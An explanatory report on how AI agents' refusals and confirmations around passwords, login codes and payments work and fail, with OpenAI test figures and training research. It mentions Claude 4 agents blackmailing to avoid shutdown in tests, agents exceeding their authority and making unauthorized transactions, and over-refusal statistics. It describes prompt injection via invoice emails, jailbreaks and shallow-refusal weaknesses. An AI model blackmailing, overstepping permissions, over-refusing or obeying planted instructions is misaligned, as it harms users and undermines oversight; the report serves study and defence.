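# How AI refusals to handle passwords, one-time codes and payments fail or are applied unevenly

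## What protects passwords, one-time codes and payments when an AI model can act?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a mailbox, a password manager or a payment card, so that it can take actions as well as produce text. Companies that sell agents train the models to refuse some requests that involve passwords, login codes and money, and to get the user's approval before carrying out others. They also run ordinary software around the model that can block an action regardless of the model's output, and banks and shops add their own checks.

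Consumers could already use such agents in 2025, and in 2026 OpenAI and Meta each released a new one. OpenAI launched its agent, Dots, in September for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened it to the $20 plan on December 2, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Dots are also on by default in the Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Meta's rival agent, Muse, is free. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, plans to fund it with a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), so Meta has a commercial reason to keep purchases quick. Zuckerberg said in October that over 10 million people had used Muse, and that demand had forced him to have the payment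 company Stripe raise credit limits; the figure comes from a headline that Fortune ran beside Tronco's *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (2026). It counts people who tried Muse, some of whom may never have given it a card. The figure of 1.2 billion weekly users in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how many agents are in use.

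### How an agent pays an invoice

A chat model returns text and a person carries out any action that follows, while an agent can act through software that runs in a loop. The software gives the model the system prompt (standing instructions that the deploying company supplies before the user's first message), the user's request, and whatever the agent has read so far. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured instruction that the software carries out, such as a payment or a database query. The software adds the result to the model's input, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or something stops it.

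A user might ask an agent to pay a plumber's $400 invoice that arrived by email. The agent finds the email, reads the amount and payment details, signs in to the plumber's payment page or the user's bank, and fills in and submits the form. Companies already advertise similar tasks. OpenAI's help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes the remote browser that the company's agents use, and its sample tasks include reconciling invoices, tracking a package and booking an appointment. The agent reads pages, clicks buttons and types into forms, and it can keep working after the user has closed the computer.

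The weak point in this sequence is when the agent opens the email. Until then, the model has worked from what the user and the company that deployed it wrote. Now its input also contains a stranger's words, since anyone who knows the user's address can send a message, and all of it reaches the model as text. OpenAI's explanation of these attacks describes the same change, from early systems in which one user talked with one AI to today's conversations, which may include content from many sources, including the internet.

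### Why a payment is harder to judge than a paragraph

A model can often tell from the request alone that it should decline to write something dangerous, such as instructions for making a poison, which are dangerous whoever reads them. An unauthorized $400 payment to a plumber is theft, but it involves the same form, button and amount as an authorized one. The same problem arises with entering a password or passing on a login code. To judge such an action, the model has to know who gave permission, for what, and up to what sum, and the text it sees is often poor evidence of these things.

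Actions can also be hard to reverse. A user can ignore a bad paragraph but may not be able to recover money sent to the wrong account. In the *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an early browsing agent, OpenAI graded tasks by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. It then ran the agent, with its safeguards off and nobody attacking it, on 100 everyday tasks such as purchases and email management. The agent made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe, and they included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The error rate is for a January 2025 model and should not be taken as current, but OpenAI still uses similar criteria. Its help page singles out actions that are hard to reverse, or that commit the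 user financially or legally, as the ones that need approval.

### Where each safeguard acts

The first protection is refusal, the model's own decision not to carry out a request. Nothing in the plumber's invoice should trigger one. But companies change what their models refuse. Operator declined banking transactions outright. With dots, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's help pages, the agent asks before making a payment, but the user has to take over to transfer money or change a password. On that wording, the rule for the $400 may depend on whether it is paid by card through the plumber's website or by transfer from the user's bank.

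The next step is logging in. A credential is anything that proves identity to a service, such as a password, an access key or a logged-in session. A one-time code is a short-lived code, sent or generated to show that the account holder is present, as in two-factor login. OpenAI's agent pauses at this step, and a second model checks the sign-in request and the destination of the details for signs of phishing. The user then types the username and password into a form that sends them directly to the remote browser, and the agent's model cannot see them. A user who keeps logins in the password manager 1Password can instead pick one there, check the web address and approve it, as Xcelcor explains.

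This arrangement protects the secret better than it protects the account. Once the user has signed in, the agent works inside a session that stays open for later tasks until it expires, so it may still be logged in when it reads something unrelated next week. The secure form also doesn't protect a password that the user pastes into the conversation or leaves in a document. Many services send one-time codes by email, and an agent that searches a mailbox for invoices can find those codes too. A code the agent can read for itself no longer shows that a person is there.

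Operator's filter scanned the screen as the agent read it and paused the agent when it detected a suspicious instruction. In OpenAI's test, the filter missed one of 77 attack attempts and raised a false alarm on 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. After one session of adversarial testing turned up new attacks, OpenAI updated the filter, raising its detection rate from 79% to 99%. The update took a day, but it depended on testers finding the attacks first. OpenAI describes real-time scanning as one of several layers of protection, alongside sandboxing (running the agent's work in a sealed-off environment) and training models to ignore planted instructions.

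Before sending money, an agent should pause and ask the user to approve that specific action. For the invoice, a useful confirmation would show the payee, the amount and the account. In the cloud browser, the request appears in the chat. This protects the user only if the model recognizes that it needs to ask and the user reads the request before approving it. Operator's watch mode, used on sensitive sites such as email, was stricter and stopped the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Individual confirmations matter more when an agent works while its user sleeps, because the user isn't watching the other steps.

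OpenAI's newer payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, takes part of that decision away from the model. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check (Pogorelec, *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, 2026). The card network issues a substitute card number for the purchase only after this approval, so a model that didn't ask for it would have no number to pay with. The wallet became available to US users of the $20 plan on December 2 (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

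An authorization check is a rule, enforced by software outside the model, that allows or blocks a tool call. A payment tool might accept only payees the user has paid before, or reject payments above $500, and the software would apply the rule whatever reasons the model gave. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes protections that include rules users can set and a separate check before a dot acts. Developers can also leave the tool out entirely. ChatGPT's personal-finance feature can analyse a user's accounts but cannot move money or pay bills, according to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, so even a user or an attacker who persuaded the model to make a payment could not make one through that feature.

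Last, the order reaches the bank or payment provider, which has its own controls and takes no part in the conversation. Mercury's *Navigating approvals*, a guide from a provider of business accounts, covers approval rules that start at a chosen amount, daily limits on what one person can send, and a setting that stops people from approving payments they started themselves. Persuasion doesn't affect these controls, but they also don't account for context, so a $400 payment to a fraudster's account may pass all of them if the threshold is $1,000.

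### Four ways the protection fails

When money leaves an account but shouldn't, or should leave but doesn't, there are four possible causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

A jailbreak is a request written by the user to make a model do what it was trained to refuse. The plumber's honest customer doesn't need one. Typically, the user has somebody else's card or login and tells the agent a story until it agrees to pay. The cardholder, shop or bank bears the loss. Asking for confirmation doesn't help, because the user who confirms the payment is the one doing the harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists confirmations as a protection against planted instructions and the agent's mistakes, but lists training and watch mode for harmful requests by the user. An authorization check or a bank's limit still applies, since neither depends on what the user told the model.

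In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an honest user's agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. The email with the plumber's invoice might contain text telling the agent to send the payment to another account. The user would lose the money, and the plumber would go unpaid. Asking the user to confirm the payment can prevent this if the request shows the payee and the user notices the change. Prompt injection can be hard to distinguish from ordinary fraud, because a well-made false invoice might deceive the user as easily as the agent. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible stories, more than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Researchers usually report both jailbreaks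 and injections by their attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the forbidden result. Each test defines that result in its own way, so rates from different tests are seldom comparable.

Protection can also lapse without an attacker. An agent may ask before paying one invoice but not the next, or ask when it uses the browser but not when it uses a connected app. In a 2025 OpenAI test, ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases that called for it, a figure the company considers an underestimate. The rate was 100% for financial transactions, so the lapses in that test involved other actions. The harm falls on the user, or on whoever receives a payment or message meant for someone else. A filter that looks for attacks won't catch these lapses, because they don't involve one.

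Over-refusal means refusing a legitimate request. For example, an agent declines to pay the plumber because the task involves a bank, and the invoice goes overdue, which hurts both the user and the plumber. OpenAI accepted a lot of over-refusal when it launched Operator. On its standard test, the agent avoided needless refusals only 55% of the time, against 90% for GPT-4o, the company's chat model at the time. The outer layers can make the same error. Pogorelec reports OpenAI's warning that shops' fraud systems may flag legitimate purchases by agents and decline or cancel them. Over-refusal is generally the safe failure for a single payment, but users can turn off some of the protection, and repeated interruptions give them a reason to do so. The cloud browser has a setting that lets the agent open every website without asking, which OpenAI advises against.

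## What do AI companies say their agents will refuse, and how often do they?

OpenAI has published rules and test scores for its agents since it launched Operator in January 2025. Over that time, its agents have come to accept more tasks that involve logins and money instead of refusing them, and they ask the user to approve or complete the riskiest steps. Anthropic, Google and Meta set their own rules, so a user of Meta's Muse, for example, can't learn from OpenAI's figures when that agent will stop and ask.

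### How OpenAI's rules changed

For Operator, OpenAI judged tasks and actions separately. A task is the user's goal, such as buying shoes, and the actions are the steps towards it, such as searching for shoes and completing the purchase. An acceptable task could include actions that needed the user's approval, such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI considered some tasks too risky, such as banking transactions and stock trading, and trained the model to refuse them entirely.

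ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, worked under similar rules. OpenAI trained it to refuse account transfers, gambling and purchases of regulated goods, and to ask before completing other purchases. It could still work in a browser logged in to the user's bank, as long as the user watched. The refusal to make transfers mattered a lot there, because an agent logged in to a bank can usually reach the transfer form.

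OpenAI set tighter limits when it introduced the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT where users delegate tasks. According to the launch version of OpenAI's help page, the browser worked only on public pages. It did not accept credentials, work with password managers, sign in to websites or complete payments, and a task stopped if a site required any of these. The limits applied to every request, whether or not the model would have judged it safe.

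The ban on signing in ended on August 25, 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announce that Plus and Pro subscribers can delegate tasks on some websites that require a login, such as signing up for a utility plan or checking the cost of an X-ray on an insurer's portal. The user still signs in, but can then leave while the agent works. On the same day, OpenAI let these subscribers set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives. Depending on the setup, a stranger's email can start the agent with nobody present, and the user may only find out when the agent requests approval.

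OpenAI promises in both the release notes and the current help page that ChatGPT will ask before it makes a payment. It also promises that the secure sign-in form hides usernames and passwords from the model, but doesn't expressly promise the same for security codes. It tells users never to paste usernames, passwords, security codes or payment details into the conversation.

With dots, the agent still doesn't transfer money under the rule that Xcelcor reported, but the user can take over and finish the task in the same browser. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, purchases need only the user's approval if they go through ChatGPT Wallet, which launched on November 13, initially for US Pro subscribers. OpenAI tells users to check for the shop's confirmation because approval doesn't prove that the order went through.

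The table compares the rules. OpenAI's usage policies also prohibit fraud and other illegal uses of any of these products.

| Product | Refused or unsupported | Needs approval | Left to the user | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Banking transactions, stock trading, regulated goods | Purchases, emails, deleting calendar events | Watching the agent on sites such as email | Searching for products and going to the checkout |
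| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Account transfers, gambling, regulated goods | Other purchases, emails | Watching the agent while it is logged in to email or a bank | Working in those accounts while the user watches |
| Cloud browser at launch | Signing in, using password managers, paying | Other actions that are hard to undo or create a commitment | Any step that needs a login or payment | Reading public pages and filling in their forms |
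| Cloud browser since August 25, 2026 | Some actions, which the help page doesn't list | Bookings, payments and, by default, visits to new websites | Entering the password and any security code | Working in the logged-in session until it expires |
| Dots, late 2026 | Contact with outside AI agents, unless the user requests it | Payments | Money transfers, password changes | Browsing, email and recurring tasks within the user's instructions |

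### What the 2025 scores measured

In its report on ChatGPT agent, OpenAI compared how often three agents refused what it calls high-stakes financial activities, such as account transfers. The first Operator refused 92% of these requests. A version that OpenAI (2025) released in May, built on its o3 reasoning model, refused 98%, and ChatGPT agent refused 89%. ChatGPT agent let through 11% of requests, over five times as many as the version it replaced. OpenAI didn't explain the drop. It also didn't say how many requests it used, so the gap between 92% and 89% could be chance.

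An account transfer is legal, and the user who asks for one usually wants it. OpenAI had its agents refuse transfers because a mistake could be costly. The 11% therefore measures how often an agent broke that rule, and in real use most of the transfers that broke it would probably be harmless. OpenAI separately scored requests that its policies prohibit outright. The first Operator refused 97% of attempts to buy regulated goods, and the o3 version refused all of them. ChatGPT agent refused 97% of a group of prohibited financial tasks that included gambling.

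Confirmation recall is the share of cases needing the user's approval in which the agent asks for it. OpenAI first measured it on 607 tasks in 20 categories, where Operator averaged 92%. The o3 version of Operator scored 94% on the same test. ChatGPT agent scored 91%, though OpenAI attributes many of its failures to scoring errors. For the original Operator, OpenAI also estimated that confirmations cut the risk from the agent's mistakes by about 90%, but this benefit depends on users noticing the mistake when the agent asks for approval.

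In the report where OpenAI published ChatGPT agent's lower score for asking, 91%, both earlier agents scored about the same. The first Operator got 90.8% and the o3 version 92.1%, each a little below its score at launch. Something in the test, the scoring or the models had changed, so only figures from the same report are safe to compare.

The o3 version asked for approval before every financial transaction tested, as ChatGPT agent later did. OpenAI didn't say how many transactions it tested in either case, so the strength of these results is unclear. The original test averaged about 30 tasks per category. If financial transactions were one category of that size, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true miss rate of almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Recall also doesn't penalize needless questions, so an agent that asked for approval before every click would score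 100%.

An agent can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything, so refusal scores should be read alongside over-refusal rates. OpenAI deliberately made the first Operator's refusals cautious. In a test using requests to agents, OpenAI reported that this version wrongly refused 30% of legitimate requests, compared with 13% for the o3 version. The 55% score for avoiding needless refusals at Operator's launch comes from a different test, developed by OpenAI for ChatGPT. Refusals of illegal activities rose from 97% to 100% between the two versions, so OpenAI reduced both kinds of error. It gave no over-refusal rate alongside ChatGPT agent's 89% score, so readers can't tell whether the agent had become more permissive in general or had failed on account transfers in particular.

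| Measure | Operator, January 2025 | o3 Operator, May 2025 | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes financial tasks refused | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| Confirmation recall, as reported at launch | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Confirmation recall, as reported in July 2025 | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Confirmation recall for financial transactions | — | 100% | 100% |
| Legitimate agent requests refused | 30% | 13% | — |

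### What OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra

The model behind dots is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers harmful requests by users and transactions that users didn't authorize.

OpenAI tested how its models handle harmful requests using conversations modeled on difficult cases from real use, including some in which ChatGPT could act through connected services. It graded the model's actions as well as its final message, because an agent can do part of the damage and still end with a polite refusal. Astra was better than earlier models at recognizing harmful requests and avoiding the harmful action. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) cites requests for help committing fraud as one example where Astra acted more safely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

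Unlike the 2025 tests, which scored refusals, these tests score safe completions, which OpenAI now reports as the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break its policies. A model can pass by refusing or by doing a harmless part of the task. This is a better measure for an agent that should help with legitimate work, but it can't show whether Astra would refuse an account transfer more often than ChatGPT agent did.

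The figures on unauthorized transactions come from simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions, but the agent could complete each one safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without the confirmation policy that users get by default, which consists of written instructions that tell the agent when to stop and get approval.

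| Model | Unauthorized transactions without the policy | With the policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% | 37% |

The fall from 38.0% to 6.8% between Sol and Astra shows how much the model itself improved. Users already had the policy, so the relevant change for them is from 7.4% to 4.3%. Terra, an older model, had a rate of 4.6% with the policy, only slightly higher than Astra's. OpenAI gives no sample sizes for these rates, so small differences are hard to interpret.

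Giving Astra the policy as written instructions made almost no difference to how often it leaked private data (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). Astra took no destructive actions with or without the policy, but unauthorized transactions remained one of its two most common failures. The tasks were deliberately difficult, so a 4.3% rate doesn't mean that 4.3% of ordinary purchases go wrong. It does show that the model sometimes spends money without permission even when instructed to ask.

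### What OpenAI publishes about dots

Dots can work for long periods and start tasks on their own, so OpenAI wrote a separate confirmation policy for them and gave it higher priority among the model's instructions than it has in Codex, its coding agent. On an even harder selection of the workplace tasks, dots produced severely harmful outcomes 0.84% of the time. That figure covers every kind of harm but counts only severe cases, so it can't be compared with Astra's 4.3% for unauthorized transactions.

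Human testers who tried to manipulate dots before launch found weaknesses in how the dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. OpenAI revised the policy, and the changes worked in the scenarios it retested, including ones in which the user had told the dot never to ask for permission. OpenAI acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remain, but exploiting them typically took extensive preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several services. OpenAI's automated email attacks had no recorded successes.

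OpenAI also tested dots on 49 tasks in which it changed the situation partway through, for example by withdrawing permission for an action. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly. The four failures involved some ambiguity about what the dot was allowed to do.

Dots did less well when they had to work out that an earlier permission no longer applied. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in the same workspace and often changed what they were authorized to do without telling them, so they had to infer the new limits from business records, earlier decisions and common sense. They exceeded their authority in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% with ten. None of the violations was severe, and OpenAI's examples are carrying information between unrelated tasks and editing a shared document. OpenAI doesn't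 say whether any violations involved money, but a dot that pays bills every month faces a similar problem, since approval for one invoice doesn't cover the next.

OpenAI also uses a second model, called Auto-review, to check some of a dot's actions before they happen. To test it, the company edited records of its employees' dots so that an action became forbidden, for instance by deleting the sentence in which the user had allowed it. It made 30 such cases in each of six categories, including financial commitments and the misuse of credentials. The reviewer generally performed well but, like the agent, had somewhat more trouble when it was unclear what the user had authorized.

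### Why the failure rates can't simply be multiplied

An agent that fails to refuse may still ask for confirmation, so two imperfect safeguards should be better than one. The 2025 scores for ChatGPT agent seem to show by how much. Suppose that users ask it for 1,000 account transfers. At the measured rate it refuses 890 and accepts 110. If it then fails to ask for approval 9% of the time, about ten transfers go through without a confirmation:

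0.11 × 0.09 = 0.0099, or about 1%.

The calculation needs the rate at which the agent skips a confirmation after wrongly accepting a transfer, which OpenAI didn't publish. The 9% comes from a separate test of many kinds of action that the agent was allowed to take once the user approved. Using it here assumes that wrongly accepting a transfer doesn't change how likely the agent is to skip the confirmation. If the agent skipped half of the confirmations for those 110 transfers, the combined failure rate would be 5.5%, and if it skipped all of them, the rate would be 11%. Using the 100% confirmation score for financial transactions instead would make it zero. The published scores don't show which of these figures is closest to the true rate.

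The failures may tend to occur together because the same model makes both decisions, usually from the same text. If it mistakes an account transfer for a routine bill payment, it may not refuse, and if it also wrongly treats the payment as already approved by the user, it may not ask for confirmation. An attacker can try to induce that mistake, and a successful attack can defeat both safeguards at once. Attackers also keep looking for cases where the model fails, so the average failure rate on ordinary requests can badly understate their chances of success.

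The Astra results give some evidence that safeguards overlap in this way. The confirmation policy removed just over 80% of Sol's unauthorized transactions. If it had worked equally well on the failures that remained after Astra's improved training, it would have cut Astra's rate from 6.8% to about 1.3%. The measured rate with the policy was 4.3%, more than three times as high. Astra's training had probably already prevented many of the failures that the policy would have caught, leaving those that written instructions are least able to prevent. Chance may account for part of the gap, since the number of tasks is unknown.

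OpenAI reported refusals and confirmations separately for ChatGPT agent. Testing both on the same requests would give the combined rate directly. The workplace tests of Astra come closer because they count completed transactions, but OpenAI doesn't separate purchases from transfers or report how much money was involved. These tests also don't show how often people approve a wrong payment when the agent asks. All the failure rates come from tests, many of them deliberately difficult, so they don't measure how often an agent pays without permission in everyday use.

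## How are models trained to refuse, and what does the training miss?

A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it rarely refuses anything. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two such models, which produced harmful answers to 69% and 85% of them. For the chat versions of these models, which had been through safety training, the rates were 0% and 2%. Safety training changes which replies a model is most likely to produce, so it makes a forbidden payment less likely but doesn't rule it out.

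### From example refusals to written policies

The simplest method is to train on example refusals. People, or another model, write replies that decline harmful requests, and the developer trains the model to reproduce them one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). For a request x and an example reply y, training reduces this quantity:

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model gives each token of the example reply a high probability, given the request and the reply so far. The model can therefore learn from every token, but only about the kinds of request in the data. The developer also needs to include helpful answers to harmless requests, or the model may learn to refuse too often.

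Preference training uses replies that the model writes itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to earn high scores from the second. Direct preference optimization uses the same comparisons without a separate scoring model. In both methods, the comparisons record which whole reply was better but not why. Both need many comparisons, including some in which the better reply is to help.

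Developers can also train models on written principles. In one method, a model compares replies against a list of rules, which replaces some of the human judgments. In a newer method, developers train the model on documents that discuss the rules and the reasons for them before it sees example conversations. This step uses ordinary text prediction, and another model can write the documents once somebody has written down the rules and reasons.

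A developer can also train a model to reason about a policy before it answers. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, the model learns from examples that include reasoning about the relevant rules and a final reply. Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that comply with the policy. The method requires a policy specific enough to apply to individual requests and a grader that applies it correctly.

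### Training for tasks with tools

An agent has to choose between acting, refusing and asking the user, so examples of refusals cover only part of what it needs to learn. For Operator, OpenAI added training data that taught the model to refuse harmful agent tasks, and it reused that data for the o3 version. It also trained the o3 version on data about when to refuse and when to ask for confirmation. OpenAI didn't publish the data or say how much it used.

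*Beyond Task Completion* (2026), a paper on training agents to use computers capably and safely, reviews several similar methods that researchers have described in more detail. One pairs refusals of harmful tasks with full examples of harmless tool use. Another trains agents in a simulated environment to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask before sensitive actions. Such training needs working imitations of mailboxes or payment services, because the developer has to score what the agent did there as well as what it wrote.

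Some agents also lack a clear way to refuse. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused the harmful tasks in the AgentHarm benchmark when they worked as plain tool-calling agents. The researchers then added a safety reasoning step and a refusal tool, which ends the task when the model calls it. Without further training, both models refused more than 90% of the harmful tasks. They still accepted a few and carried these out more fully than before, probably because they hadn't recognized them as harmful.

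### Competing aims and narrow coverage

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for failed refusals: competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can set these aims against each other. The conflict is present even during safety training. In the method behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, the model earned a reward for good replies but paid a penalty for moving too far from the model it started as. In simplified form:

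objective = reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

A large β protects the model's general abilities, but it also preserves more of the model's earlier behavior. Wei and colleagues argued that making the model larger wouldn't remove this conflict, because the conflict comes from the training objective.

Mismatched generalization means that safety training covers fewer situations than the model can handle. GPT-4, for example, could follow requests in an unusual format that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't understand, but it refused harmful requests less reliably in that format. Wei and colleagues tried 28 attacks on two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, and for each of 32 harmful requests, at least one attack worked on each model. Claude refused every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other kinds of attack still worked.

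Evidence from Anthropic's own models has since supported the coverage explanation. In tests with fictional companies, Claude 4 models working as agents sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this happened largely because safety training had left a gap, rather than because safety training had accidentally encouraged it or because it had come from training for other abilities. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behavior had consisted of chats without tools. When they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of these chats, behavior in the agent tests improved faster, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

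*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) adds evidence that a combination of attacks can succeed against a model that resists each one separately. Developers still train and test safety overwhelmingly on text, according to *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), so they probably cover payments less thoroughly than conversation.

### Refusals that depend on the first words

Safety training can also act mainly on the start of a reply. When Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful instructions, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Training had changed the probabilities of the first few tokens much more than those of later ones. When the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal to the version without safety training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. Even a model without safety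 training will usually continue a refusal once it has started. So a safety-trained model may have little to bring it back to refusing if its reply starts differently.

Training on example refusals and preference training both allow this shortcut. People who write example refusals don't normally start helping and then change their minds, so the model sees few examples of recovering from a harmful opening. In preference training, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little feedback on how it would continue from one.

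*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) traces the problem to a training signal that is strong for early tokens and weak for later ones. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains that once a refusal has begun, its remaining words are easy to predict, so the model learns little from them. It also finds that the weakness isn't limited to the opening, so protecting only the first words isn't enough.

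Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which often made it harder to attack. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead has the model write an assessment and a decision before it replies. However, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence for shallow training comes from selected models and settings, and doesn't show that safety training changes only a model's style.

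A model that has mainly learned to refuse by opening its replies with "I cannot" may not have learned to withhold a tool call, which has no such opening. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested this in *Before Retrieval Begins*, using seven small open models and a tool that fetched web pages. They trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, with no tool calls in the data. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, while the models kept using the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. Training on written refusals can therefore reduce harmful tool calls, but the best of the three models still called the tool for more than a quarter of harmful requests. Training damaged tool use in the other four models, two of which stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. The researchers trained each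 model only once, and fetching a page is much less serious than sending money.

### Does reasoning first help?

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested whether four open reasoning models handle harmful and harmless requests better when they reason before answering. For 70–97% of prompts, turning reasoning on did not change whether a model usually refused or complied. None of the models got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed, even when the text appeared to weigh both sides. The researchers could often predict the outcome from the model's internal state before it produced any visible reasoning.

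*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a different failure, in which some reasoning models recognize a harmful request while thinking but lose the tendency to refuse just before they answer. The two results come from different tests and may both be right for the models tested. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) provides more evidence that refusals don't depend on reasoning. After the researchers disabled parts of two models that were important for reasoning, the models' internal signals still separated harmful prompts from safe ones. Ri and colleagues tested only open models of moderate size, so it remains unclear how much the largest commercial models gain from reasoning about safety.

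### Why examples alone may not carry over

A single training example can fit many rules. If the training data shows an agent declining a $5,000 transfer, a model could learn to avoid banks, distrust new payees or refuse large sums. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed this by training two copies of a model on identical statements about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first learned from documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other from documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first then preferred affordable items in areas such as art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

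Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect when they tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving as an agent. Their tests gave it opportunities for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests. The results improved much more when the AI in the examples also explained its values. A far smaller set of conversations worked just as well, even though the user faced the dilemma in them and Claude only gave advice.

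| Additional training | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with good behavior | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, with reasons explained | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More cases with reasons explained | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

A model trained on cases similar to a test can score low for misbehavior on that test and still misbehave elsewhere. Such training didn't reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits of other situations, while the advice data gave the best overall result in an older version of the audit. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The quality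 of the explanations also mattered. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written principles.

Li and colleagues got comparable results with other models. Training on documents explaining the principles, then on example conversations, cut misaligned actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on examples with reasoning, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment, cut the rates to 48% and 14%, though with enough examples it did as well on the second model. Explanations also made one model less likely to reinterpret its rules to justify harmful actions. It did so in 20% of cases when trained on the rules alone, 12% when the researchers added more detailed rules, and 2% when they added explanations.

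None of these experiments involved passwords or purchases. They suggest that a company should explain why an agent needs permission to spend, and then test the agent on payments unlike those in its training. A better score on familiar payments alone would be weak evidence that the training worked.

### The price of more refusals

Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse legitimate ones. Ri and colleagues compared six training methods on four models, and none reduced both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones on any model. One method cut Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. Another did the opposite on GPT-OSS-20B, cutting refusals of harmless requests from 44.9% to 14.8% but raising harmful compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since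 the o3 version of Operator improved on both measures.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures both errors together in agents. It contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should act in one version of each task, and a single change in the other version means it should decline or ask. The changes cover eight scenarios, including missing information, contradictory instructions, failed tools and high-stakes actions. The agent can spot some of the problems at once but has to find others while working. A model gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly.

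Under this scoring, an agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. An agent that ignores the details and acts with probability p has a p(1 − p) chance of getting both versions right, which is at most 25%.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. Averaged across models, agents handled 80.6% of the tasks correctly when they should act but only 59.1% when they should stop. The two leaders had different weaknesses:

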